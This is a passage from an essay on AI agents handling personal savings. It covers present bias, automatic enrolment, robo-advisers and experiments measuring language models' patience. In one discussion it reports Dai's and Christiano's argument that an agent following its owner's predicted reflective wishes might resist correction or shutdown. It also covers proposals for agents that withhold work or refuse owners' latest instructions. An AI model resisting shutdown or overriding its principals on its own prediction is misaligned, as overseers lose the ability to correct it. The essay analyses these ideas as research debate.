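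The two findings may be compatible. Only 4% of Afghans saved with a bank, so some of the employees may have been learning what regular saving was like. British workers were moving between jobs in a country where pensions were familiar, and those who already had a pension may have felt less need for another.

### Robo-advisers that change what people own

A robo-adviser is software that recommends investments, and often buys and sells them, based on a client's goals and tolerance for risk. Most of the research on robo-advisers is about how they invest money that clients have already saved.

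*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied more than 55,000 Vanguard customers who had managed their own investments before signing up for the company's robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. These customers were fairly wealthy, with a median portfolio of about $408,000. Human advisers explained the plan at the start, and software then did the trading.

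| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Share in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Share in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Share in equities | 56% | 59% |
| Average annual fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The customers' Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe asset per unit of risk) rose by 16.1% because their risk fell, even though expected returns also fell slightly. Lower risk helps wealth compound. For example, cutting a portfolio's volatility from 12% to 10% adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to its long-run growth. But the service charged up to 0.30% a year, more than customers saved on fund fees. Customers also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments.

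Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal because customers chose to sign up. Still, the software picked the new portfolios, so it is the most likely cause of the change in holdings. The results are not evidence about patience, because the study did not measure whether customers spent less or contributed more of their income.

Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière studied a robo-adviser in French employee savings plans that proposes a portfolio and alerts savers when their holdings drift too far from it. Savers can ignore the advice. Those who used the service paid more attention to their accounts, traded more, took more risk and earned higher risk-adjusted returns. Vanguard's customers, by contrast, had spent less time on their investments, so a robo-adviser can improve a portfolio either by doing the work for its owner or by getting the owner to pay more attention.

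Financial advice often fails when customers have to carry it out themselves. Rossi and Utkus conclude that carrying out advice automatically is crucial to its success. They cite an experiment that offered unbiased advice to German households, very few of whom followed it.

Advice about debt is easier to judge than advice about investments, since the cheapest way to repay a set of loans doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. In *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions*, Chak, Croxson and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment for the UK's financial regulator in which people divided a sum of money among several loans. In one problem they had £1,000 and three loans with annual rates of 22.5%, 45.9% and 49.5%. The best plan was to pay off the 49.5% loan and put the remaining £121 towards the 45.9% loan, which left £28.81 in interest for the month. Putting everything towards the 22.5%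 loan left £45.57.

Everyone solved three problems alone. For the next three, some people could get a robo-adviser, either free or for a fee, while a control group continued without one. The robo-adviser filled in the best answer, which the user could change. Then everyone solved three more problems alone.

On the first three problems, people missed out on 21.9% of the savings they could have made. Using the free robo-adviser cut this by 19.6 percentage points. The average reduction among everyone offered it was only 14.6 points, because people turned it down in about a quarter of the problems. Of those who used it, 5.7% replaced its answer with a worse one, and they tended to distrust algorithms.

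People who had used the robo-adviser didn't learn from it, even when it came with an explanation. The control group improved the most in the last three problems because it had had more practice. The robo-adviser corrected mistakes in arithmetic and financial knowledge. Nobody could show more or less patience by using the robo-adviser, because the experimenters had fixed the amount available for repayment.

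### An app that makes the deposits

Gimme5, an Italian app, changes how much people put aside. Users can invest as little as €1 in mutual funds and set rules for automatic deposits. Most choose a monthly amount, but a rule can also deposit money whenever their football team wins or they walk a certain number of steps. Users can delete a rule at any time for free.

Gargano and Rossi's *Set it and Forget it* (2025) found that 41% of users had set up at least one automatic saving rule, and that these users automated 73% of their deposits on average. People with an active rule deposited about €88 a month more than people without one. But someone who has just had a pay rise might set up a rule because they have decided to save more, so the difference doesn't measure what the rule itself added.

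To separate the two, the researchers sent notifications about the rules to a random selection of people who joined in late 2024. The notifications roughly doubled the share who set up a rule, from 15.4%. Adopting a rule because of the notification led people to deposit significantly more but hardly changed their withdrawals. This is the clearest evidence that automatic deposits can raise the amount people save in an account they chose for themselves. But the app's records don't cover users' other accounts or debts, so some of the money may have come from those, as it did in Britain.

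The saving rules often ended early. In their first year, monthly rules ran for about nine months on average and daily rules for about five. Daily rules still brought in slightly more money (€556 versus €497) because their users had committed to larger amounts in total.

Rules also stopped people from trying to time the market. People who made every deposit by hand tended to invest after prices had risen, and earned 1.5 percentage points a year less than the funds they had invested in. People who automated all their deposits earned the same as their funds. By the previous section's arithmetic, a gain of 1.5 points would close half the gap between humans and the patient holders. But users still controlled when to start and stop their rules, and they often set them up after good returns and cancelled them after bad ones, particularly for equity funds.

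### Inertia and present bias

Defaults can make the same kind of worker look patient or impatient. One company in the overview by Beshears and colleagues raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay. Among employees with 15 to 24 months at the company, the share saving 3% was 28% under the old default and 4% under the new one. The newer employees were probably no more patient than the earlier ones. In Britain, about three in ten private-sector employees with this type of pension contribute the legal minimum, according to the Pensions Commission.

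The Afghan experiment tested several explanations for this inertia. Employees knew that a lottery had set their default, so they had no reason to treat it as advice. They could change it by calling or texting the human resources department. Text messages meant to draw attention to the choice had almost no effect, which suggests that most employees hadn't forgotten about it. People who scored as more present-biased were more likely to stay at their default, whichever one they had. A session with a financial consultant got people to switch, especially the part that calculated how much they would save at different rates.

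Present bias therefore helped to keep people at the default, because working out a better plan took effort now and the benefit came later. It also kept people who had started at zero from saving. A default uses people's tendency to put off decisions but doesn't weaken their wish to spend.

Choi and colleagues describe a model in which present bias makes automatic enrolment work at first, but also leads people to spend the savings after they leave a job, when the money becomes easy to reach. Locking the account until retirement would prevent this, but it would hurt anyone who needs the money sooner.

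Choukhmane and Palmer estimate that about half of the people in their sample are present-biased, or tempted to spend now at the expense of later, and don't realize it. They infer this because some people keep paying into a pension while carrying credit card debt for as long as six years, which their model can't explain if preferences are consistent over time. In the model, automatic enrolment alone does little for people's lifetime welfare, but combining it with Britain's higher minimum contributions is worth as much as a 0.5% increase in spending during retirement, or 1.4% for the present-biased.

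Workers under the British minimum couldn't go back to a lower rate and stay in the plan, and leaving meant giving up an employer contribution that grew from 1% to 3% of salary. Opt-outs didn't rise significantly as the minimum went up. In the American plans with automatic increases, employees could refuse an increase and stay at their old rate, and more than half refused the first one. The British plan is therefore closer to a commitment device, although the employer's money was part of what kept people in.

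Inertia also weakens when the default contribution rate is too high. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, by Beshears, Guo and colleagues, describes a plan in which only 25% of employees were still at the default after a year. Choukhmane estimates that ordinary inertia is equivalent to a cost of about $250 per contribution change. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because they left out people's ability to make up for low saving later. A $250 cost is enough to delay a small change, but it won't stop someone who wants to spend a large balance.

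An AI agent could fix several weaknesses in automatic saving. It could move an old pension to a new employer's plan before the owner withdrew it. It could also carry over the contribution rate the owner had reached, which Choi and colleagues suggest building systems to do automatically. And it could do the planning that deterred the Afghan employees from choosing a rate. But the agent would also make it easier to stop saving. Someone who can cancel a plan with one sentence, and have the agent fill in the withdrawal forms, no longer faces most of the effort that kept earlier savers at their defaults.

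## Which of a person's preferences should the agent serve?

Suppose someone tells their agent in January to put $500 a month into retirement savings, and in June tells it to stop and book a holiday instead. Both instructions come from the person who owns the money. If the agent obeys in June, it may be helping them abandon the plan out of present bias, but if it refuses, it disobeys its principal.

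Copying the principal more closely doesn't settle which preferences the agent should serve. *Guardian Angel* (2026) proposes language models that emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences, to make principal and agent as nearly one as possible. But a faithful copy of the present-biased person in the first section's table would also plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100. A reader of *Guardian Angels*, a post about the same idea, objected that human desires are so inconsistent that it is unclear what it means for an agent to be "allied with its principal".

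### What people ask for when they program an agent

Alex Imas, the economist who debated Trammell and Patel, is running an experiment with Leo Bernstein on what they call guardian agents. They first measure participants' own preferences, including how they trade off money now against money later. They then ask participants to program the preferences of an agent that will face the same choices on their behalf. The agent does make those choices, so the instructions have consequences.

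Imas reports that people give the agent the preferences they aspire to have, rather than the ones they showed in their own choices. For example, they want it to steer them towards better information than they usually consume and to encourage them to see other people. Imas agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that such agents would wait for the second marshmallow, as in the test of children's self-control.

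This result comes from *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting podcast interview recorded while the study was still running. Imas gave no figures, so the size of the gap between people's patience and their agents' is unknown.

Its meaning also depends on when the agent acts, which Imas didn't specify. If the agent chooses next month, a present-biased person should program it to be patient, since neither payment is immediate. People who did this would be using the agent as a commitment device as soon as one was available. If the agent chooses immediately, the same model predicts that they will tell it to take the $100. If people programmed it to wait anyway, that would mean either that they think differently when writing a rule than when making a choice, or that they want to look good to the researchers.

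### The person at the prompt

Most people haven't programmed their agents in this way. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, MIT researcher Schrage builds on Schelling's work on self-management to argue that every delegation takes one side in the conflict between a person's present and future selves, and that by default it favors whichever self wrote the prompt. Schrage therefore worries about an agent that is perfectly loyal to the wrong version of its principal, rather than one that is disloyal, which is the usual worry among economists.

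The paper opens with a chief financial officer who reviews seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight and approves nearly all of them to get to bed. The officer had set the company's priorities for the quarter when rested. To serve both the tired officer and the rested one, the agent needs instructions for what to do when their preferences conflict.

Schrage's remedy is a charter of standing instructions, which the principal writes in advance. The sample charter forbids the agent to treat the principal's latest instruction as "automatically superior to commitments" made earlier. When an instruction conflicts with an existing commitment, the agent has to point this out and show what would likely be lost by going ahead. For important decisions, it must ask what assumption, criterion for success, constraint or trade-off has changed. In one example, an officer has told the agent to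 flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more, then at 11 p.m. orders it to push such a renewal through. The agent records the conflict and raises it with the officer before either complying or refusing.

A stricter tool, which Schrage calls Reflective Escrow, applies to consequential conflicts. The agent completes the work but doesn't release it until the user submits a revised instruction that changes one of those four things and doesn't just reword the old instruction.

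A saver could write a charter that covered any withdrawal before the age of 60. If the saver asked to withdraw money in June, the agent would ask what had changed since January. Losing a job would be a new constraint, but wanting a holiday probably would not. The agent would point that out to a saver who wanted a holiday, but the sample charter would still let the saver go ahead.

Escrow would be harder to get past, but someone who wants a holiday badly enough can always say their priorities have changed. Schrage writes that a revision "that costs nothing to fake was never a commitment at all", so the agent must judge whether a stated reason is genuine. The paper reports no trial of either tool and acknowledges borrowing the vocabulary of game theory without the mathematics.

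The agent's records might be more useful than the barrier. Schrage would have the agent track the gap between what people committed to and what they did, and how each change of plan turned out. After a few years, a saver could see which withdrawals they were glad they made.

Savers may resist a strict barrier anyway, since people seem reluctant to give up the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 scenarios from everyday life and work, found that people were often happy to let AI do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

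### Choosing as if one had thought it over

A charter specifies when the agent should question an instruction, but the agent also needs some idea of what a better decision would be. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that it should aim for what the person would choose after applying their most considered judgment to all the information available at the time. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to moral judgments. The person needn't do all the reflecting, since an algorithm could do much of it.

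They write D(X) for the decision a person makes and D\*(X) for the one they would make on reflection, where X stands for their preferences and circumstances. The error is the difference:

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

People who would let everyone choose for themselves assume that the error ε is close to zero. Automatic enrolment depends on ε having the same sign for nearly everyone, so that pushing people to save more brings them closer to D\*. Systems that recommend what similar people chose depend on the errors averaging out. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that reduce each person's error without assuming its sign.

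Even saving more is not always in a person's interest. More than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wish they had saved more, but someone facing eviction or going without an important medical procedure may need to save less. Someone else might visit their ageing parents less often so that they can contribute more to their pension, and no bank record would show how much those visits were worth to them.

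Ludwig and colleagues use the first trial of Save More Tomorrow as their model. In that trial, a financial consultant talked to employees before they decided anything. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their contributions immediately, 56% arranged to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. The consultant had noticed that people tended to give up when the planning software recommended the maximum, and so limited the advice to an increase of five percentage points unless an employee was willing to do more. An algorithm could offer everyone a conversation like this and add forecasts of their health or risk of losing their job.

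But nobody can observe D\*, and behavior is an ambiguous guide to it. Suppose an agent sees its owner take $100 today instead of $110 next month. A present-biased owner would probably want help waiting, but an owner who is equally impatient at every date got what they wanted. The agent could tell them apart by offering the same two amounts a month apart next year, because only the present-biased owner would choose to wait for the larger one. Real decisions rarely separate the two explanations this clearly, and Ludwig and colleagues say that inferring what people want from what they do will require more precise models of behavior than economists now have.

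They suggest testing whether a choice is stable. Researchers could show a random sample of users new framings and arguments, and a choice that reflects considered judgment should not change. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect, and the evidence on defaults gives one reason. Inertia kept most of the Afghan employees in the previous section at their default despite text messages, so their choices would have passed a mild version of the test. A person who always takes the $100 today would also pass.

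### Obeying the owner and keeping up with rivals

An agent that predicts its owner's considered judgment will sometimes predict something the owner denies wanting. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about such cases in the discussion of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption holds that people with loyal AI can gain as much influence as a rival AI with similar resources.

Dai saw a fundamental tension between deferring to people and competing on their behalf. An agent that follows its owner's short-term wishes will also carry out the owner's mistakes, while a rival AI plans for its own goals with superhuman skill. Dai compared this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. A player may know that the opponent is gaining the better position but have no remedy except to hand every move to an AI whose only aim is to win.

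Christiano replied that a short-term wish can be broad. An owner can ask the agent to make money and "then make sure that I remain in control" of it. This is a wish about the near future, and the owner doesn't need to know which investments will achieve it. The agent can put its owner in a strong position and ask later how to use it. Christiano also meant the wishes people would hold on reflection. Another reader asked whether an agent serving short-term wishes would feed people junk food because they like the taste. Christiano said that people judge even the near future partly by what it leads to.

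Dai thought this answer created a new danger. An agent that follows its owner's predicted reflective wishes may not be "corrigible", the word researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used for an AI that cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. If the agent predicts that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist being shut down, and the prediction could be wrong. Christiano expected a well-calibrated agent that declined correction to be right on average, but acknowledged that it might be safer to make agents always accept correction, even when their owners would on reflection have preferred otherwise.

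Christiano's plan to ask later runs into a problem with savings, because a present-biased owner's answer depends on when the agent asks. The flexible resources he wants the agent to gather are also the easiest to spend.

Christiano argued that caring less about the distant future would cause people only a one-time loss of influence. Dai pointed out that this may be false for people whose values are inconsistent over time. In the earlier example, humans who delegated half their wealth ended up with a stable 82% of the total, because nobody withdrew more than the agreed 1% a year from the delegated half. If owners persuaded their agents to release another 1% every year, that half would grow at 3% while the patient holders' wealth grew at 4%, and the human share would keep falling towards zero.

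An agent that refused those requests would protect the human share, but it would be relying on its own prediction of what the owners really want. Only the owners' considered judgment could confirm that prediction, and their actual requests contradict it.

### The planner can be wrong too

Most of these proposals have the agent follow the preferences a person has when making a plan rather than the ones they have later, when they want to break it. Imas noted that behavioral economists have argued for decades about whether to measure welfare by the self who bought the gym membership or the self who wakes up and doesn't want to go. An interviewer pointed out that people sometimes run into a burning building to save someone, and that a cool-headed agent might talk them out of it. Imas agreed that reflective preferences could sometimes be the less empathic ones.

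According to Schrage, the charter has authority because the person wrote it after deliberation, at a distance from temptation, and willing to be judged by the results. Schrage doesn't claim that the planning self is superior. Distance is a good reason to trust a plan when the problem is present bias, but it also means that the planner knows less. For example, a person who set a savings rate in January didn't know that a parent would fall ill in June.

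People may also describe aspirations they have little intention of making sacrifices for. In the audiobook experiment from the first section, most participants would pay something for help getting to the gym, but few would pay much. Imas's participants face real consequences, which should discourage empty answers, but a few experimental choices require much less sacrifice than thirty years of reduced spending. Imas also wondered whether an agent that commits someone to better behavior reflects who they are or only the constraints they are under. Ideally, people would grow into their aspirations and eventually stop needing the agent.

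Aspirations also change. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an AI adviser that keeps separate models of the user as they are and the person they want to become, and gives advice that narrows the gap. A user who once aspired to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat meat offered by a generous host. The adviser cites the aspiration, and the user replies that they no longer hold it.

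A user may disown a value because the adviser misunderstood them from the start, because their values have changed, or because they still hold the value but now find it inconvenient. Lang calls it the anchoring problem that it is hard to choose between an adviser that "drops anchor", holding people to values they have outgrown, and one that "chases the horizon", accepting every excuse.

Lang would presume in favor of the values a person has endorsed after deliberation, but would not treat them as decisive. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Huck's considered judgment is mistaken, and an agent that held him to it would have done harm.

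Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user question each other and must both give reasons. A large, abrupt change in the user's goals with little explanation needs a better justification than a small, well-explained one. The adviser can also consider how the user feels about the change. Someone who feels they have betrayed themselves may be giving in to temptation, whereas someone to whom the old goal now seems foreign has more likely changed their mind. The adviser updates its model only for a good reason, but it doesn't veto what the user does.

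This conversation would probably be useful to a saver who planned at 30 to retire at 55 but wants the money at 45 to start a business. However, it favors people who argue well, and it doesn't prevent a withdrawal.

The conversation could also change the preferences it is meant to uncover. Lang worries that users will accept an adviser's account of their values because they think it knows them better than they know themselves, and that their values will then change to match the account. This influence could make users less patient. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which advice from a computerized agent made future delays feel longer and led people to make less patient financial choices.

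### Telling an agent or showing it

Even someone with settled preferences has to communicate them to the agent. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people do this better by writing instructions or by letting the agent see their past choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then describe their preferences in a prompt. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, and agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict those choices.

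| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the written prompts. The prompts did worse largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while the AI's descriptions averaged 1,546. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

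These choices involved risk but no waiting. Ellis and Huang scored each agent by how well it predicted people's choices, which would be the wrong test for present bias. An agent that learned from someone who always takes $100 today would predict that person's choices very well and repeat their mistake. Ellis and Huang leave present bias to future research, noting that it can make a person's true preferences unclear.

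Written instructions can also reflect a person's quirks. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained with each other as buyers and sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and they correlated with the characteristics of whoever wrote the instructions. Two people who both want to save more could therefore end up with agents that differ considerably in patience because one wrote a better prompt.

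A personal agent will usually have both its owner's instructions and a record of what the owner does. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information. When the instructions and the record implied different choices between lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If models differ in the same way over saving, someone who asks their agent to be patient but spends impatiently could retire with more or less money depending on which provider they chose.

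## How patient are current AI models when they choose for a user?

Many people will never tell their agent how much they mind waiting for money, so the agent will act on its model's default level of patience. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured this default in 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

### A hundred dollars now or more later

The researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar. They repeated every question 20 times and swapped the order of the two options in half of the repetitions.

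Someone who applies a fixed interest rate takes the $100 if the later sum is below a cutoff and waits if it is above. At 5% a year, the cutoff for a one-year delay is about $105. Fish and colleagues looked for the rate whose cutoffs best matched each model's choices, so a lower rate means more patience. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 if a model always switches at the cutoff and lower if its choices are more erratic.

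| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Rate for one month | Rate for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.5% |
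| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 12.6% |

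Newer models tended to be more consistent but were not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had about twice the implied rate of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All 16 models were far more patient than the present-biased person in the first section, who needed more than $144 in a month to give up $100 today. Even Gemini 3 Pro Preview would usually wait a month for anything above about $102. But none was as patient as the imagined agent in the first section, which kept saving at any return above about 0.1% a month.

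The rates may not measure patience. An adviser with no view about patience could recommend waiting whenever the offer paid more than a safe investment, because a user who needed money sooner could draw on savings. US Treasury bills paid around 4% in 2025, so this rule would produce rates much like those of the OpenAI models.

Many of the models had their highest rate at the one-month delay, which looks like present bias. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be allowing for the trouble of waiting. A fixed cost of $1 would add about 12 percentage points to the implied annual rate over one month, but only about 0.2 over five years. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation mentioned emergencies, the chance that the user would forget to claim the money, and the small gain. Every question offered the $100 immediately, so the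 experiment can't separate present bias from a fixed cost of waiting. Moving both payments back a year, as in the previous section's test for present bias, would help.

### When the user states a rate

In a separate experiment, Fish and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with an annual interest rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%. This measures how well a model applies the user's patience, regardless of what it would have chosen by default. They made the test hard by using the two later sums just below each cutoff and the two just above it.

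The 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Six, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had scores that round to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was thus among the most accurate models when given a rate, even though it was among the least patient without one. An owner can apparently get an agent to accept a 1% return by asking it to, at least for a single choice between two sums.

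Changing the user's name had almost no effect. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in implied rates. This is reassuring, since a name shouldn't matter. A model's patience can still change, though, because the same models changed their choices when the prompt contained a reason to do so.

### Asking for patience in words

Few people know their discount rate as a percentage, so they are more likely to ask an agent to think long-term than to give it a rate. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how 12 models responded to this kind of instruction. Each model saw eight questions offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The one-week payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the questions, and the model had to give the number of the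 first question at which it would wait.

The researchers told the models to be "future-oriented" in one condition and "present-oriented" in another, and compared the discount factors implied by their answers. These factors could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the two conditions could differ by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both work through a problem before answering, came close to that difference. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

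Models adapted even less to who the user was. The two reasoning models became more patient when told they were a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a disaster. But none of the 12 models changed when told they were a person in Iran, Europe or the United States. This may not be a fault, because people in the same country differ widely in patience, so an agent would do better to learn about its user than to guess from a location.

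Fish and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o, which applied a stated interest rate correctly 98% of the time. The rate may have been easier to follow than an instruction to be patient. Fish and colleagues also let GPT-4o explain its reasoning before choosing, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues allowed it to return only a number. Their stakes were a few cents, and their models are now old. Newer models may follow vague instructions better, but a saver who writes "be patient" still leaves the agent to decide how patient to be.

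### Changing patience inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a large set of numbers to the next. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that determine whether a model favors short-term or long-term options. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

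One method was to run the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copy the model's internal numbers at one point from the first run into the second, and see whether the choice changed. This and three other methods pointed to the second half of the model's 36 layers. In these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed an ordered pattern. Just before the model began its answer, that pattern turned into a preference for one of the two options.

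The researchers then steered the preference directly by adding a fixed set of numbers to one layer while the model was running, leaving the prompt unchanged. At the most effective layer, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the numbers made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, steering towards the long term shifted the model's advice from immediate problems to strategy. Stronger steering made the writing worse. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the steering results come from one small model.

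They also gave models a standard questionnaire on sooner and later rewards. A typical person's answers imply that $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, while Claude's and Gemini's answers imply about $95. Qwen3-4B also looked patient on the questionnaire, but not when the researchers varied the later reward to find where its choice would change. When they had the model write out its reasoning first, it took $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be useful immediately. In other cases it wrote reasons for taking the money today but then chose to wait.

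### Which option comes first

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on larger sums. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The Claude models and GPT-5.4 picked that option at least 95% of the time, while many smaller models did no better than chance.

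Other prompts set no deadline, leaving the models to show which option they favored. For some of them, the answer depended mainly on the order of the options:

| Model | Chose the ten-year option when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 55% of the time, averaged over both orders of the options, but this mostly reflects a habit of picking the second option rather than moderate patience. Fish and colleagues swapped the order in half of the trials, which keeps such a habit from biasing the average. An owner's agent may make each choice only once, however, so the order could still affect what it picks.

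Choosing the ten-year option doesn't require much patience. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18% a year, so a model that applied a discount rate near 5% would always wait. GPT-5 had an implied rate of 4.9% in the *EconEvals* test, but GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, waited in only 62.5% of the prompts that offered $100,000. *EconEvals* leaves open whether its rates carry over to other settings.

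*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. When it varied the amounts and delays together, most models, including several reasoning models, did not respond in the regular way that discounting predicts. A model can earn a high reliability score by switching cleanly at a cutoff for each delay, without following one consistent rule across combinations of amounts and delays.

### Patience over many steps

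A saving agent has to keep choosing to wait after its first decision. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test to measure whether agents do this. At each of about 20 steps, they told an agent that another minute had passed, and the agent either waited or ate the marshmallow. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned two.

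In 19,200 runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 76% of agents waited to the end. About half of those that gave in did so at the first step. At any given step, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent assigned to play a child as for one assigned to play an adult. When the researchers removed the descriptions of age and appetite from the prompt, nearly every agent waited, so most of the impatience had come from those descriptions.

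Other features of the setup had smaller effects. Agents that could see what others were doing gave in more often. Making agents question themselves before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help them wait. These runs used one small model, and the waiting was only described in text, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would manage savings over years.

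Patience also affects how agents bargain, because a patient party can hold out for better terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. Each agent's prompt gave its own discount factor and the other side's. These discount factors accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains.

Liang and Xu distinguish a principal's economic patience, which is how much delay actually hurts them, from the strategic patience they write into the agent's prompt. A firm that urgently needs supplies can send an agent that bargains as if the firm had plenty of time. More patience was not always more profitable, because the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

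### Whoever writes the instructions sets the patience

In these experiments, a model's patience can change with an interest rate in the prompt, an assigned character, a change inside the model or the order of the options. The results are not evidence that any of these models has a stable long-term aim of its own, but they don't rule one out, because an agent with such an aim could still apply whatever rate its user stated in a hypothetical choice.

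A user who states a clear discount rate can probably get an agent to apply it to simple choices. If the user doesn't state one, the choice depends on the model's default, which varies enough between models to change the outcome. Offered $100 now or $140 in five years, GPT-5 mini would usually wait and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would usually take the $100.

Providers have more ways to set an agent's patience than users do. They train the model, can add instructions that the user never sees, and can alter the model's internal workings, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did. They can also change an agent's patience unintentionally. If a user's agent had moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, its implied rate would have risen from 5.4% to 11.3%, even with the same instructions.

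## Can a commitment hold if the principal can dismiss the agent?

An agent that always obeys its principal's latest instruction cannot hold the principal to an earlier one. To do so, it must be able to refuse the latest instruction, which means the principal no longer fully controls it. The saver who set up a $500 monthly deposit in January and wanted a holiday in June must choose between these two kinds of agent when hiring one. Even an agent that would refuse the saver's request in June offers little protection if the saver can dismiss it and appoint another within minutes.

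### The price of early release

Suppose a saver can take $100 on a future date or wait another year for $120. Their β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, their δ is 1, so present bias is the only reason they discount the future. Before that date, they want to wait. When it arrives, they value the $120 at 0.7 × 120, or $84, so they prefer the $100.

If an agent holds the money, the saver will now pay up to $16 for early release. The commitment survives only if releasing the money costs the agent or its provider more than that. At any lower cost, the saver and whoever bears that cost can make a deal that both prefer at that moment. The deal is bad by the standards of the saver's own plan, because at a price of $10, the saver gives up $120 next year for $90 today.

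The saver's earlier self can't prevent this by paying more. In January, a sophisticated saver values the extra $20 at only $14 (0.7 × 20) and would pay at most that much in advance for a firm commitment, while the later self would pay $16 to break it.

A provider that charges 1% of assets a year would lose about $1 in fees by releasing $100, so fees alone won't make it refuse. The 10% American tax penalty on early retirement withdrawals is a stronger barrier, because the government doesn't bargain with individual savers. But it would leave this saver with $90, still more than the $84 at which they value waiting. (They owe income tax in either case.)

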